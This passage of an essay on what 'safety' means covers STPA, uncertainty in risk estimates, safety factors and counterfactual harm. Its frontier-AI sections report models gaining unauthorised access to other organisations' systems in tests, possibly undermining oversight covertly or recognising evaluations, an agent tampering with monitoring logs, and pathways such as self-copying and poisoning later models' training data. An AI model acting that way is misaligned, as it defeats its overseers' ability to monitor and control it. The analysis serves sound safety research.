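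| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The proposal appears before today's blood test is back | Propose a dose only after the result, and within a set time of it |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant renews the daily dose after the patient has started to bleed | Stop renewing within a set time of a report of bleeding |

The last step is to find out why any of this might happen. Whoever or whatever controls a process relies on a picture of the process's current state, which STPA calls a *process model*, and that picture may be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that is landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, a sensor registers a touchdown, and the computer, treating the craft as landed, disables the thruster in mid-air. Similarly, the dosing assistant might rely on a three-month-old kidney test. Or the doctor might believe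 that the assistant checks kidney function, while the designers believed that doctors would do it.

Leveson reports a real case much like this last one. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, without any harm, but this operation was of a new type that required it, and nobody had told her. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible, and everyone thought that someone else was giving the drug. The same omission happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's approach and found these causes. If the investigation had stopped at the nurse's omission, none of them would have been corrected.

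The hospital then has to act on what it has found. Leveson would first try to eliminate a hazard, then to make it rarer, and only as a last resort to limit the damage. Her example is the tubes that carry medicine, oxygen or food to a patient. If their connectors have different shapes, nobody can join the wrong ones. Rules and training only make the mistake rarer, and detecting a wrong connection helps only if someone reverses it in time. She thinks combining prevention with a way to recover is usually safest.

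The hospital might stock the blood thinner only in vials so small that no nurse could draw up a tenfold dose without noticing. It might also add a dose ceiling and keep an antidote on the ward. The nurse can be a safeguard too, but according to Leveson, people can catch errors only if they can tell that something is wrong, learn it in time and have some means of intervening. If the system shows the nurse the dose but not the kidney result, she cannot tell that the dose is wrong.

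### What the method yields and what it leaves open

The hospital's earlier estimate put deaths from tenfold errors at one in 10 million proposals. Managers could see from that figure how large the problem was, but designers could not tell from it what to build. The STPA tables give designers requirements before there are any recorded errors to count. This timing matters because most design decisions that affect safety come in the first phases of a project. Leveson's 2003 paper cites an estimate of 70 to 90 per cent.

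System safety grew out of projects that had no useful accident record to learn from. Within 18 months of the US Air Force putting 71 Atlas F missiles into service, four blew up in their silos during tests. Leveson describes a silo accident in which the elevator's designers had considered how to raise a fuelled missile for launch, but not how to lower it, still full of fuel, after a drill. The mechanism held the missile for all but the last five feet of the descent. The designers could have found this flaw without a failure rate, by asking when the command to lower the elevator would be unsafe.

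A constraint can also protect against causes that nobody has thought of. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) grants that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents. For example, a working dose ceiling blocks an order for ten times the correct dose, whether the error came from software, a typing mistake or a mix-up between two patients.

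Estimates of risk are still needed despite these advantages. ISO/IEC's procedure also begins with a list of hazards, and a hospital could use STPA to draw up that list and then estimate the risk of each one. STPA also does not determine how much to spend on safety. Connectors of different shapes prevent mix-ups, but Leveson acknowledges that universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient. The requirements also leave some thresholds unset, such as how weak a patient's kidneys must be before the standard dose is forbidden, and how many minutes may pass before the assistant stops renewing a dose. To set these thresholds, doctors have to judge how likely harm is above and below each one. They also have to decide which of the remaining hazards to accept.

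### If nothing is absolutely safe

Critics of the harm-based definition say that nothing would count as safe under it, since even a correct dose of a blood thinner can cause bleeding. Leveson herself wrote in a 2003 paper that "Nothing is absolutely safe". Her position makes sense if freedom from loss is a goal rather than a test that a system passes or fails. A fire brigade aims for nobody to die in a fire, but a death doesn't necessarily mean that the firefighters did their job badly.

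Leveson advises against making "zero accidents" an official target. She describes schemes that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People reported fewer incidents, but serious accidents increased, because workers hid minor incidents and nobody learned from them. She would rather encourage people to report incidents.

This reply separates deciding whether a system is safe from deciding whether to use it, which the risk-based definition treats as one decision. After a death, the hospital can admit that its assistant was not safe and still keep using it, perhaps because doctors without it would kill more patients. It would tell patients that it accepts a certain number of deaths for the sake of the benefits, without calling that number "safe". This is more candid, but purchasers and regulators need a word for systems that are good enough to use, and they would have to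 find one other than "safe".

Another reply is that "safer" can be useful even if nothing is perfectly safe, just as one table can be flatter than another though no table is perfectly flat. In *Safety Engineering*, Hansson also separates absolute from relative safety, and considers absolute safety an ideal that engineers can approach but never fully attain. He finds both concepts useful, but experts and the public often misunderstand each other because they use the same word for both.

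The safety of two versions can sometimes be compared without knowing probabilities. If a new version of the assistant closes every route to harm that the old one closed, plus one more, and opens no new ones, it is safer however likely each route is. Most real changes are less clear-cut. A new version might prevent overdoses but delay urgent treatment. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that safety may involve several criteria whose trade-offs conflict or cannot be compared. To say which version is safer overall, the hospital has to compare their risks.

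### When safety constraints conflict

The first two constraints in the hospital's list can conflict, because a strict dose ceiling may delay treatment for a patient who needs an unusually large dose.

Leveson discusses a conflict of this kind in aviation. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out. On a Germanwings flight, the co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson still favours locked doors, because cases where an unlocked door would be better are "much less likely" than cases where the lock is needed. She is comparing risks, though without figures. In a 2003 paper, she wrote that subjective judgements about likelihood are usually adequate for deciding which hazards to deal with first. In the same paper, she quotes Jerome Lederer, who headed safety for NASA's crewed space flights, as saying that system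 safety covers the whole range of risk management.

Safety engineering therefore still has to consider risk. This is compatible with the harm-based definition, which allows engineers to use risk as a tool. But the definition changes what they do first. Given the dose ceiling, they would look for a design that satisfies both constraints, such as an override that needs a second doctor, before asking which patients to put at risk. If no such design exists, they compare likelihoods and record the remaining potential for harm as a hazard.

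Extra controls of this kind can create new problems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents arise from complexity, and a second doctor is one more person who may be asleep or misinformed. *Unsafe at any AUC* instead agrees with Leveson that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still because it reduces both risk and complexity, which is another reason to try small vials before requiring a second doctor's signature.

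### Harm prevention as the aim of a field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field of AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the *Safety Conception*. They think many researchers would agree with it if asked, but act as if a narrower definition were true.

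Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower definitions of AI safety. According to the *Catastrophic Conception*, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. According to the *Engineering Conception*, it is a branch of safety engineering, and work counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods. They ask which definition best explains what the field's typical projects have in common, and which would do most to reduce harm.

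On the first question, they point out that the field includes both philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs, connected by the aim of preventing harm. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophy. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the experimental work on existing models and would separate problems that share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

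Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around a different definition of safety. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, while the other two rule out some useful projects in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent more harm than the others. To the worry that it would neglect catastrophes, they reply that work on preventing catastrophes would still come first if it had the most merit, but would not get priority automatically. They suspect that it does not have more merit than other work.

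This argument is close to circular. A community that ranks projects by expected harm prevented will prevent the most harm if its estimates are right. But if people tend to overlook disasters that have never happened, a rule that reserves some effort for them might prevent more harm than case-by-case ranking. Because the ranking uses expected harm, the harm-based definition of the field also needs risk as a tool, just as Leveson's definition does.

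The definition also does not cover all ethical work on AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on uses of AI that would help people flourish, unless that research also aims to reduce harm.

Their proposal sets an aim for researchers but doesn't define when a system is safe, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Ladkin and the standards. Habli could accept it and still define safety by acceptable risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* also emphasizes harm but takes a much narrower view of the field. It argues that AI safety should focus on harms that are happening now, and rejects questions about disasters from hypothetical future inventions. The Safety Conception includes many of the topics Ladkin objected to in 2018, such as data poisoning, provided that the researchers are trying to prevent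 harm, though their experiments may still measure only reliability.

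## Can the probability of harm be known well enough?

People who call a system safe because its risk is acceptable need at least a rough idea of how likely harm is. If nobody can know the probability of rare disasters, the risk-based definition is least useful where mistakes would do the most harm.

Decision theorists say a decision is "under risk" when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "under uncertainty" when they don't know them or know them too imprecisely. Under uncertainty, people may not even be able to list the outcomes. (This technical sense of "risk" is different from the combination of probability and severity.) Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives roulette as an example of a decision under risk and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of one under uncertainty. He makes the same distinction in an earlier paper, *Philosophical Perspectives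 on Risk*.

Hansson thinks almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and that engineers who treat the probabilities as known have simplified the problem. They may know from experience how often a component fails, but not whether that rate holds in a new setting. They also can't predict how people will react to a new design. Some drivers with better brakes, for example, drove faster or braked later. Similarly, a hospital might measure how many wrong doses its doctors catch in their first month with an AI assistant, but the doctors might check less carefully once they trust it.

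### The unsinkable ship

The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. People therefore thought it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines that a shipbuilder now produces a convincing plan for a ship that is unsinkable according to calculations. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere, so the lifeboats should be left out according to a cost-benefit analysis. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep them, because the calculations may be wrong, and the result could then be disastrous.

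Some invented numbers show how much a small doubt about the analysis matters. Suppose the ship carries 2,000 people, lifeboats for all of them cost $10 million over its working life, and the analysis gives a 1 in 200,000 chance that it will sink in that time. On average the lifeboats save 0.01 lives, at $1 billion per life. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that the ship has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking if it does. This adds 1 in 1,000 to the probability of sinking, so the lifeboats save about two lives on average, at $5 million each.

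A defender of risk analysis could say that this only corrects the calculation, since cost-benefit analysis also supports lifeboats once the analyst includes the chance of his own error. Some decision theorists hold that a rational person always has a probability for everything, including the chance that an analysis is wrong. But Hansson finds it hard to see how anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for its own possible mistakes. The 1 per cent was a guess. If the chance of a serious mistake were 1 in 10,000, each life saved would cost about $330 million, and the lifeboats would again seem a waste of money.

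A weakness of Hansson's argument is that it sets no limit on how many precautions engineers should add. The calculations might also be wrong about the lifeboats, which could justify a second set, or another ship sailing alongside. Lifeboats are an easy case because they are cheap compared with a ship and help no matter why it sinks. To decide on less obvious precautions, engineers still have to judge which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be.

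### Safety factors and barriers

Engineers protected people against faulty calculations long before they used probabilities. One way is to use a *safety factor*. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. Hansson lists five things such factors are meant to compensate for: heavier loads or weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. In principle, statistics could deal with the loads and the materials. The other three are mistakes in the engineers' theory or in how they apply it, and tests of steel won't reveal how common such mistakes are.

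Even for materials, data are often too scarce on the rare, very weak samples that matter most. Suppose a type of beam has an average strength of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and must carry a load of 40. Engineers may not be able to tell from their tests whether the strengths follow a gamma or a lognormal distribution, which have similar bell-like curves. Under either distribution, about 15 or 16 per cent of beams are weaker than 80. But about one beam in 21,000 is weaker than 40 under the gamma distribution, compared with about one in 335,000 under the lognormal. Finding out which is right would take an enormous number of tests, and it is cheaper to make the beam stronger.

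Another method is to put several independent barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Sweden plans to enclose its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround these with clay, and bury everything deep in rock. Hansson writes that the whole series would not be necessary by the usual standards of risk analysis. The extra barriers are useful because the clay may hold the waste if the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations.

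Barriers can also make a very small probability easier to support. If two barriers each fail once in about 32,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together about once in a billion. Engineers could test each barrier separately without waiting for a one-in-a-billion event. But if one in 1,000 failures of the first barrier has a cause that also defeats the second, both fail about once in 31 million demands, over thirty times as often. In a hospital, a doctor and a nurse who read the same wrong kidney result on the same screen are not independent barriers. This method therefore replaces a probability that engineers could not measure with an assumption of independence, which is easier to examine but also hard to prove.

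### Does uncertainty belong to risk?

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Niklas Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson argue that safety depends on the probability and severity of harm and also on epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether one's own probabilities, models or lists of possible outcomes are right. As evidence, they point to engineers who add another barrier even after estimating that it will almost never be needed.

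Suppose the hospital can choose between two dosing assistants. The first kills an estimated one patient per 100 million doses, based on years of records from similar hospitals. The second kills an estimated one per 200 million, based on a simulation by its supplier. Many people would feel safer with the first assistant despite its higher estimate, and Möller, Hansson and Peterson can say that they are right to feel that way.

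In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. He proposes an intersubjective concept instead, which depends on what people jointly have reason to believe.

Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, defends the older view that safety is the opposite of risk, but he changes what "risk" means. He led the group that wrote his field's standard glossary, the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018). It gives several definitions of risk, including "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences of an activity", and treats expected harm and similar figures as ways to describe risk, not as the risk itself. One such description combines the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them (typically a probability), and the background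 knowledge behind both, with a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. The glossary then defines "safe" as without unacceptable risk, and "safety" as the antonym of risk. Aven (2023), in *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk*, notes that recent frameworks make uncertainty a main component of risk.

Aven would therefore say that the second assistant may carry more risk, because the knowledge behind its estimate is weak. Möller, Hansson and Peterson would say that it may be less safe even though its risk is lower. They would all give the hospital the same advice, so this part of their dispute is only about words.

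They do disagree in substance with anyone who applies the usual definition of risk mechanically. If risk is only a combination of probability and severity, the second assistant counts as safer because its estimate is lower. The hospital could avoid this by raising the probability to account for its doubts about the simulation, as in the example of the ship, but it would again have to guess how much to raise it. Aven's three-part description doesn't remove this problem either. It requires the hospital to record that its knowledge is weak, but has no rule for weighing weak knowledge against a low probability, so two experts who accept the description could still choose different assistants.

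Another question is whether safety depends only on the system or also on what people know about it. When engineers inspect a sound bridge, they become less uncertain about it, but the bridge gets no stronger. If uncertainty is part of safety, the inspection alone made the bridge safer. Someone who defines safety as the avoidance of harm can say that the bridge was safe all along and that the inspection gave people better grounds for saying so. This description seems clearer, and someone who defines safety as acceptable risk can adopt it too. Habli makes a similar distinction when he asks engineers to state how confident they are in their claim that a system is safe.

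Aven would like the two traditions to work together. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) notes that Leveson, Hollnagel and others debating approaches to safety have said little about risk, and argues that risk science methods would help judge those approaches.

### Three billion hours without an accident

How much can a good record prove? Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through *n* hours without one is then

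P(no accident in *n* hours) = e^(−λ*n*)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, statisticians look for the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 hours without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate is about 3 in 1,000 per hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone doesn't show that.

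Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. For a clean record to support this rate, 3/*n* must be no more than one in a billion, so *n* must be at least 3 billion hours. One machine running day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours. Alternatively, 300 fleets of the size regulators once assumed could accumulate them, but none could have an accident of the relevant kind. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The hospital's limit of one death per 100 million proposals is less strict, but at a million proposals a year, supporting it would still take 300 years without a death.

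The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes in the meantime. If the supplier updates the assistant every three months, the records of older versions are evidence about the new one only as far as the versions behave alike. New drugs, sicker patients or less attentive doctors can also change the rate.

Engineers can still support estimates of small probabilities with physics, tests of components and barriers, and records of near misses, which are more common than accidents. Aircraft designers do this before an aircraft carries passengers. But the evidence then depends on a model of how the parts combine, which is the situation that worries Hansson. A claim to meet the limit of one in a billion is no better supported than that model.

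### Many rare hazards

Koopman points out a further difficulty for self-driving cars, which he calls the heavy tail. A car meets a few kinds of dangerous surprise often and a great many kinds very rarely. Each rare kind may seem negligible, but together they can cause most of the harm.

Compare two imaginary cars that both meet a dangerous surprise once in 100,000 hours on average.

| | Car with few hazards | Car with a heavy tail |
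|---|---|---|
| Kinds of dangerous surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rate of each kind | Once in a million hours | Once in a billion hours |
| Surprises in 3 million test hours | About 30 | About 30 |
| Share of kinds found | About 95 per cent | About 0.3 per cent |
| Rate after engineers fix what they found | About once in 2 million hours | Still about once in 100,000 hours |

Both cars have the same record after the test. The first car's 30 surprises are mostly repeats, so the engineers find nearly all of its ten problems and make the car about twenty times safer. Almost all of the second car's surprises are new, so the engineers fix about 30 of its 10,000 problems and barely change the rate. They could keep fixing real faults for years, and accidents would still happen almost as often as before.

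Each of the second car's hazards occurs at most once in a billion hours, which would meet aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. But aviation regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 such kinds of failure. The car has 10,000, so their combined rate is a hundred times what the regulators intended.

A heavy tail is a problem for both definitions of safety. People who define safety as acceptable risk can't estimate the total risk from the few hazards they have seen, and people who try to close every route to harm won't think of all 10,000. Constraints that work whatever the cause, like the dose ceiling, are more promising. A car that slows down whenever its sensors can't identify something ahead may avoid hitting a fallen mattress, a kangaroo and a person in a costume, even if its designers never thought of any of them. But this depends on the car detecting when it has failed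 to identify something, so it won't slow down if it mistakes the person in the costume for a bush.

### Harm that somebody intends

Attacks are deliberate, unlike a crash caused by a mattress falling onto the road. Attackers choose when and where to strike, and they change their methods when defences improve. The frequency of past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the probability of future ones. For example, a flaw in the hospital's software might be almost harmless until somebody publishes instructions for exploiting it, and then be exploited within a day.

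Ladkin had doubts about measuring the probability of an attack, so in his 2019 reply to Hunter he proposed another way of describing the risk, which he writes as "cybersecurity-risk", with a hyphen, to mark it as a different kind of thing. He describes five stages that lead up to a successful attack. Since people may not know which stage an attacker has reached, they would list each possible stage with the conditional probability that the attacker is already at the next one, instead of giving one number.

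A hospital might divide an attack into stages, such as finding a flaw, getting into the network, obtaining a doctor's account and changing the dose ceiling. If the staff find a stranger's program on one computer, they can no longer assume that nobody has entered the network, and should ask how likely it is that the attacker also has a doctor's account. A yearly probability of attack would not lead them to that question as directly.

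Ladkin's proposal still contains probabilities, and those are hard to measure too. He says only that each stage has "at least a qualitative likelihood". But judging the likelihood of one step, with evidence about that step, is easier than judging the likelihood of a whole attack in advance. Listing the stages also shows where the hospital could interrupt the attack.

A 2026 essay on AI that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies a similar idea to losing control of AI systems. According to the essay, loss of control often starts with a breach at some level of oversight, such as an AI agent tampering with the logs its operators use to monitor it, and then escalates. Engineers do not normally face this problem with physical structures such as bridges. An AI system that might act against its overseers resembles an attacker more than a worn part, so its past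 behaviour may be misleading.

### What "low" risk means for frontier AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to assess a risk of this kind in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A long section covers *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. The worry is that a model with access to an organisation's systems could use that access in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. It previously rated the risk as very low, and changed the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

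The argument resembles a calculation of expected harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, explains that Anthropic separates several kinds of misalignment and treats the harm from each as roughly the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that its models have undiscovered misalignment that is severe and widespread.

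Multiplying verbal ratings of probability can give a result that is hard to interpret, because each rating may cover a wide range. If "low" covers anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the product of three low probabilities could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. Aviation also uses verbal classes, but its regulators attach a number to each.

Much of Anthropic's case rests on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly. If that is true, the fact that nobody has observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose someone puts the chance of hidden severe misalignment at 10 per cent. Finding nothing should lower that to about 1 per cent if monitoring would catch such misalignment nine times in ten, but only to about 9 per cent if monitoring would catch it one time in ten. The conclusion depends on how good the monitoring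 is, which is harder to test the better a model is at hiding. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and may realise more often than it believes that they are being evaluated.

Even a very large number of observations doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Suppose it had also established that none of them contained the start of a catastrophe, and that future transcripts would be similar. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe would be about one in 160 million per transcript, which would still allow about six catastrophes in the next billion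 transcripts. Future transcripts will also differ from these, because they will come from more capable models with more access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They based their review only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

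So "low" here is an informed judgement about particular models at a particular time. It is still informative, because Anthropic raised its rating after the incidents and METR could check the reasons for it. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, the rating may not hold for the next model, since AI developers are trying to make their models more capable. A hospital that measured a low death rate, by contrast, could expect the rate to continue while conditions stayed the same.

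The harm-based claim that no foreseen behaviour of a model can lead to catastrophe is harder to support than the claim that catastrophe is unlikely, because it allows no exceptions. It also depends on a list of what could go wrong. Anthropic's report covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of later models, and Anthropic has to argue that these are enough.

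Narrower claims are easier to manage. For example, engineers can enforce and check the safety constraint "No model under test can reach the internet" without knowing anything about a model's aims. Testers can try to break it, and a single connection proves it false. In the four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet. Once Anthropic discovered this, it knew exactly which constraint had failed, which it could not have learned from a revised probability. But one of the incidents took place in January 2026 and Anthropic did not find it until August, so for seven months anyone who relied on the constraint would have wrongly believed that it had held.

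## Which harms count, and who bears them

Even if the hospital knew every probability exactly, it would still have to decide which outcomes to count as harm. Suppose its dosing assistant never contributes to a wrong dose, but interrupts nurses so often that some become exhausted and anxious. The assistant may be safe if only physical injury counts as harm, but may not be if mental suffering counts too. This problem arises for both families of definition, because both rely on the concept of harm.

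### Physical, psychological and systemic harm

Safety engineers have mostly dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because nearly everybody agrees physical harm is bad, people can usually observe and measure it, and older machines could do little other harm. AI systems can also treat job applicants unfairly or spread false information. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, therefore wanted "safety" to cover *systemic harms*, which affect whole communities or institutions.

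Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm to the traditional list but leave out systemic harm. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Another example, which shows how a product can harm someone without physical contact, is a 2023 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of the group's prompts on the subject. The group chose prompts likely to bring out harmful answers, such as "thinspiration", so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

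They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes frustration. Such a low threshold works because they define safety by acceptable risk, so a chatbot that occasionally frustrates people can still be safe. Someone who defines safety as freedom from harm can't adopt this definition of harm unchanged, because frustrating a single user would make a chatbot unsafe. Leveson avoids this problem by letting stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable.

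Fearnley and colleagues' case against including systemic harm is mainly practical. They show how engineers could assess the risk of abusive output from a chatbot using a diagram with the output at the centre, causes such as poor monitoring on the left, consequences such as distress on the right, and safeguards in between. Such a diagram is much harder to draw for the erosion of democracy, which has no single event to put at the centre and depends on politics, culture and the economy over many years.

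They also worry that safety would come to include everything people value. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who said that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched the concept to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly argued that it would be odd to make the US agency that protects workers from physical harm also responsible for preventing discrimination and retaining laid-off workers. An engineer who has to prevent every bad outcome has no guidance on what to do first.

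This is a good reason not to give engineers the whole list, but some systemic harms are easy enough to measure. If the dosing assistant makes more errors for one ethnic group, the hospital can detect this by comparing error rates, and the resulting injuries are physical. In Koopman and Widen's example, robotaxis as safe as human drivers could still increase road deaths by attracting passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. This harm is spread across a whole transport system, but people can count the deaths. Engineers' ability to assess a harm therefore depends less on whether it is systemic than on whether someone can trace how the product contributes to it.

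Fearnley and colleagues assign the remaining harms to "ethical AI", which covers social, political and economic harm as well as safety. They suggest thinking of safe systems as a subset of ethical ones, but this seems to be the wrong way round. They also say that safety is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be ethical, which would make ethical systems a subset of safe ones. A hiring program that discriminates without distressing anyone could then be safe but unethical. This position is coherent, but it would allow the program's makers to truthfully advertise it as safe.

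### How the meaning of "safety" widens

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as single or unintentional acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or threatening someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

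Fearnley and Habli find vertical creep in AI safety's inclusion of everyday mental wellbeing, and horizontal creep in its inclusion of systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence. Classing existential threats as horizontal creep is debatable, since human extinction would kill everyone, and killing people has always counted as harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risks also include the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. The extent of the creep also depends on what one thinks safety originally covered. Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury, such as trauma, in the traditional meaning of safety, while *Risk of What?* describes psychological harm as peripheral to it.

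They do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall. It can draw attention to previously overlooked suffering and encourage developers to specify in a safety case which harms they considered. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word becomes useless in practice. Specifying the harms helps whichever definition of safety one prefers. For example, if a hospital learns that the supplier assessed its assistant for physical injury but not for stress among nurses, it knows it still has to check for stress.

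### Harmed compared with what?

Whether Dora harms clinicians depends on what its use is compared with. Clinicians may be more tired than they would be with a mixture of easy and difficult cases, but less tired than if they had to see every patient themselves.

Many philosophers hold that an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This is the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. They compare an action *a* with a *default action* *d*, such as giving no treatment:

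expected harm of *a* = Σ P(*y* under *a* and *z* under *d*) × max(0, U(*z*) − U(*y*))

Here *y* is the patient's outcome if the doctor does *a*, *z* is the outcome the same patient would have had under *d*, and U measures how good an outcome is for her. The sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. Because of the maximum, only patients who do worse under *a* than under *d* add to the sum, so benefits to others can't cancel out their harm. If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under *a* but would have lived under *d*.

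They illustrate this with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug saves 60 per cent of the patients who would otherwise die and has no effect on anyone else. The second cures 80 per cent of all patients but kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died, the results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

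| | No treatment | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the drug saves | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Patients the drug kills who would have lived | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Survivors in total | 500 | 800 | 800 |

A patient's risk of death is 20 per cent with either of two drugs. The first saves 300 people who would have died without treatment and harms nobody. The second saves 400 such people but kills 100 who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Here the default is no treatment, and the gain is 300 lives with either drug.

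A patient might reasonably be indifferent between the two drugs, since she has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with either. A doctor may still prefer the first because it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Measuring the harm also has a practical use, since it shows how many lives the hospital could save by knowing whom not to treat. If only the second drug were available, a test for the allergy would let the hospital leave the 200 allergic patients untreated. Half of them would live, which would raise the number of survivors from 800 to 900. No such test could improve the results of the first drug, because no patient does better without it.

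This example is not a decisive objection to defining safety by acceptable risk. The two drugs look the same if the hospital measures the risk of dying, but they differ if it measures the risk that the drug will kill someone who would otherwise have lived. A careful reader of the standards could choose the second measure, because the standards are about the risk of harm, and counting bad outcomes does not measure harm.

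Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. In an ordinary trial, 50 per cent of patients would survive untreated and 80 per cent would survive with either drug. These figures alone are compatible with each drug killing, in every 1,000 patients, anywhere from 0 to 200 who would have lived without it. To find out that the first drug kills none of these patients and the second kills 100, doctors have to know how the drugs work. When doctors don't know this, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit, but it is 200 for both drugs, so it doesn't help doctors choose between them.

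In a more realistic example, they used a statistical model of trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. According to the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90 per cent and the average improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. "Harm" here means that patients do worse than they would have without the drug. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which researchers can't check directly in trials.

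They also prove a theorem about AI systems that choose actions only by their outcomes, without considering what would have happened otherwise. Under fairly weak conditions, there is always some change in circumstances after which such a system can choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its developers retrain it. An action is needlessly harmful here if another would do less harm and be at least as good for the user overall. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common.

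### Choosing the default

The formula doesn't determine the default action. Suppose a patient dies untreated, though the first drug would have saved her. If her doctor had a duty to give her the drug, the natural default is treatment, so the doctor harmed her. If a passer-by with no such duty failed to treat her, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by didn't harm her, though he may still have behaved badly.

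Richens and colleagues use this distinction to solve the *omission problem*. Suppose Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple counterfactual account implies that she harmed him. If the default is that people keep their own clubs, she only failed to benefit him. But if Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

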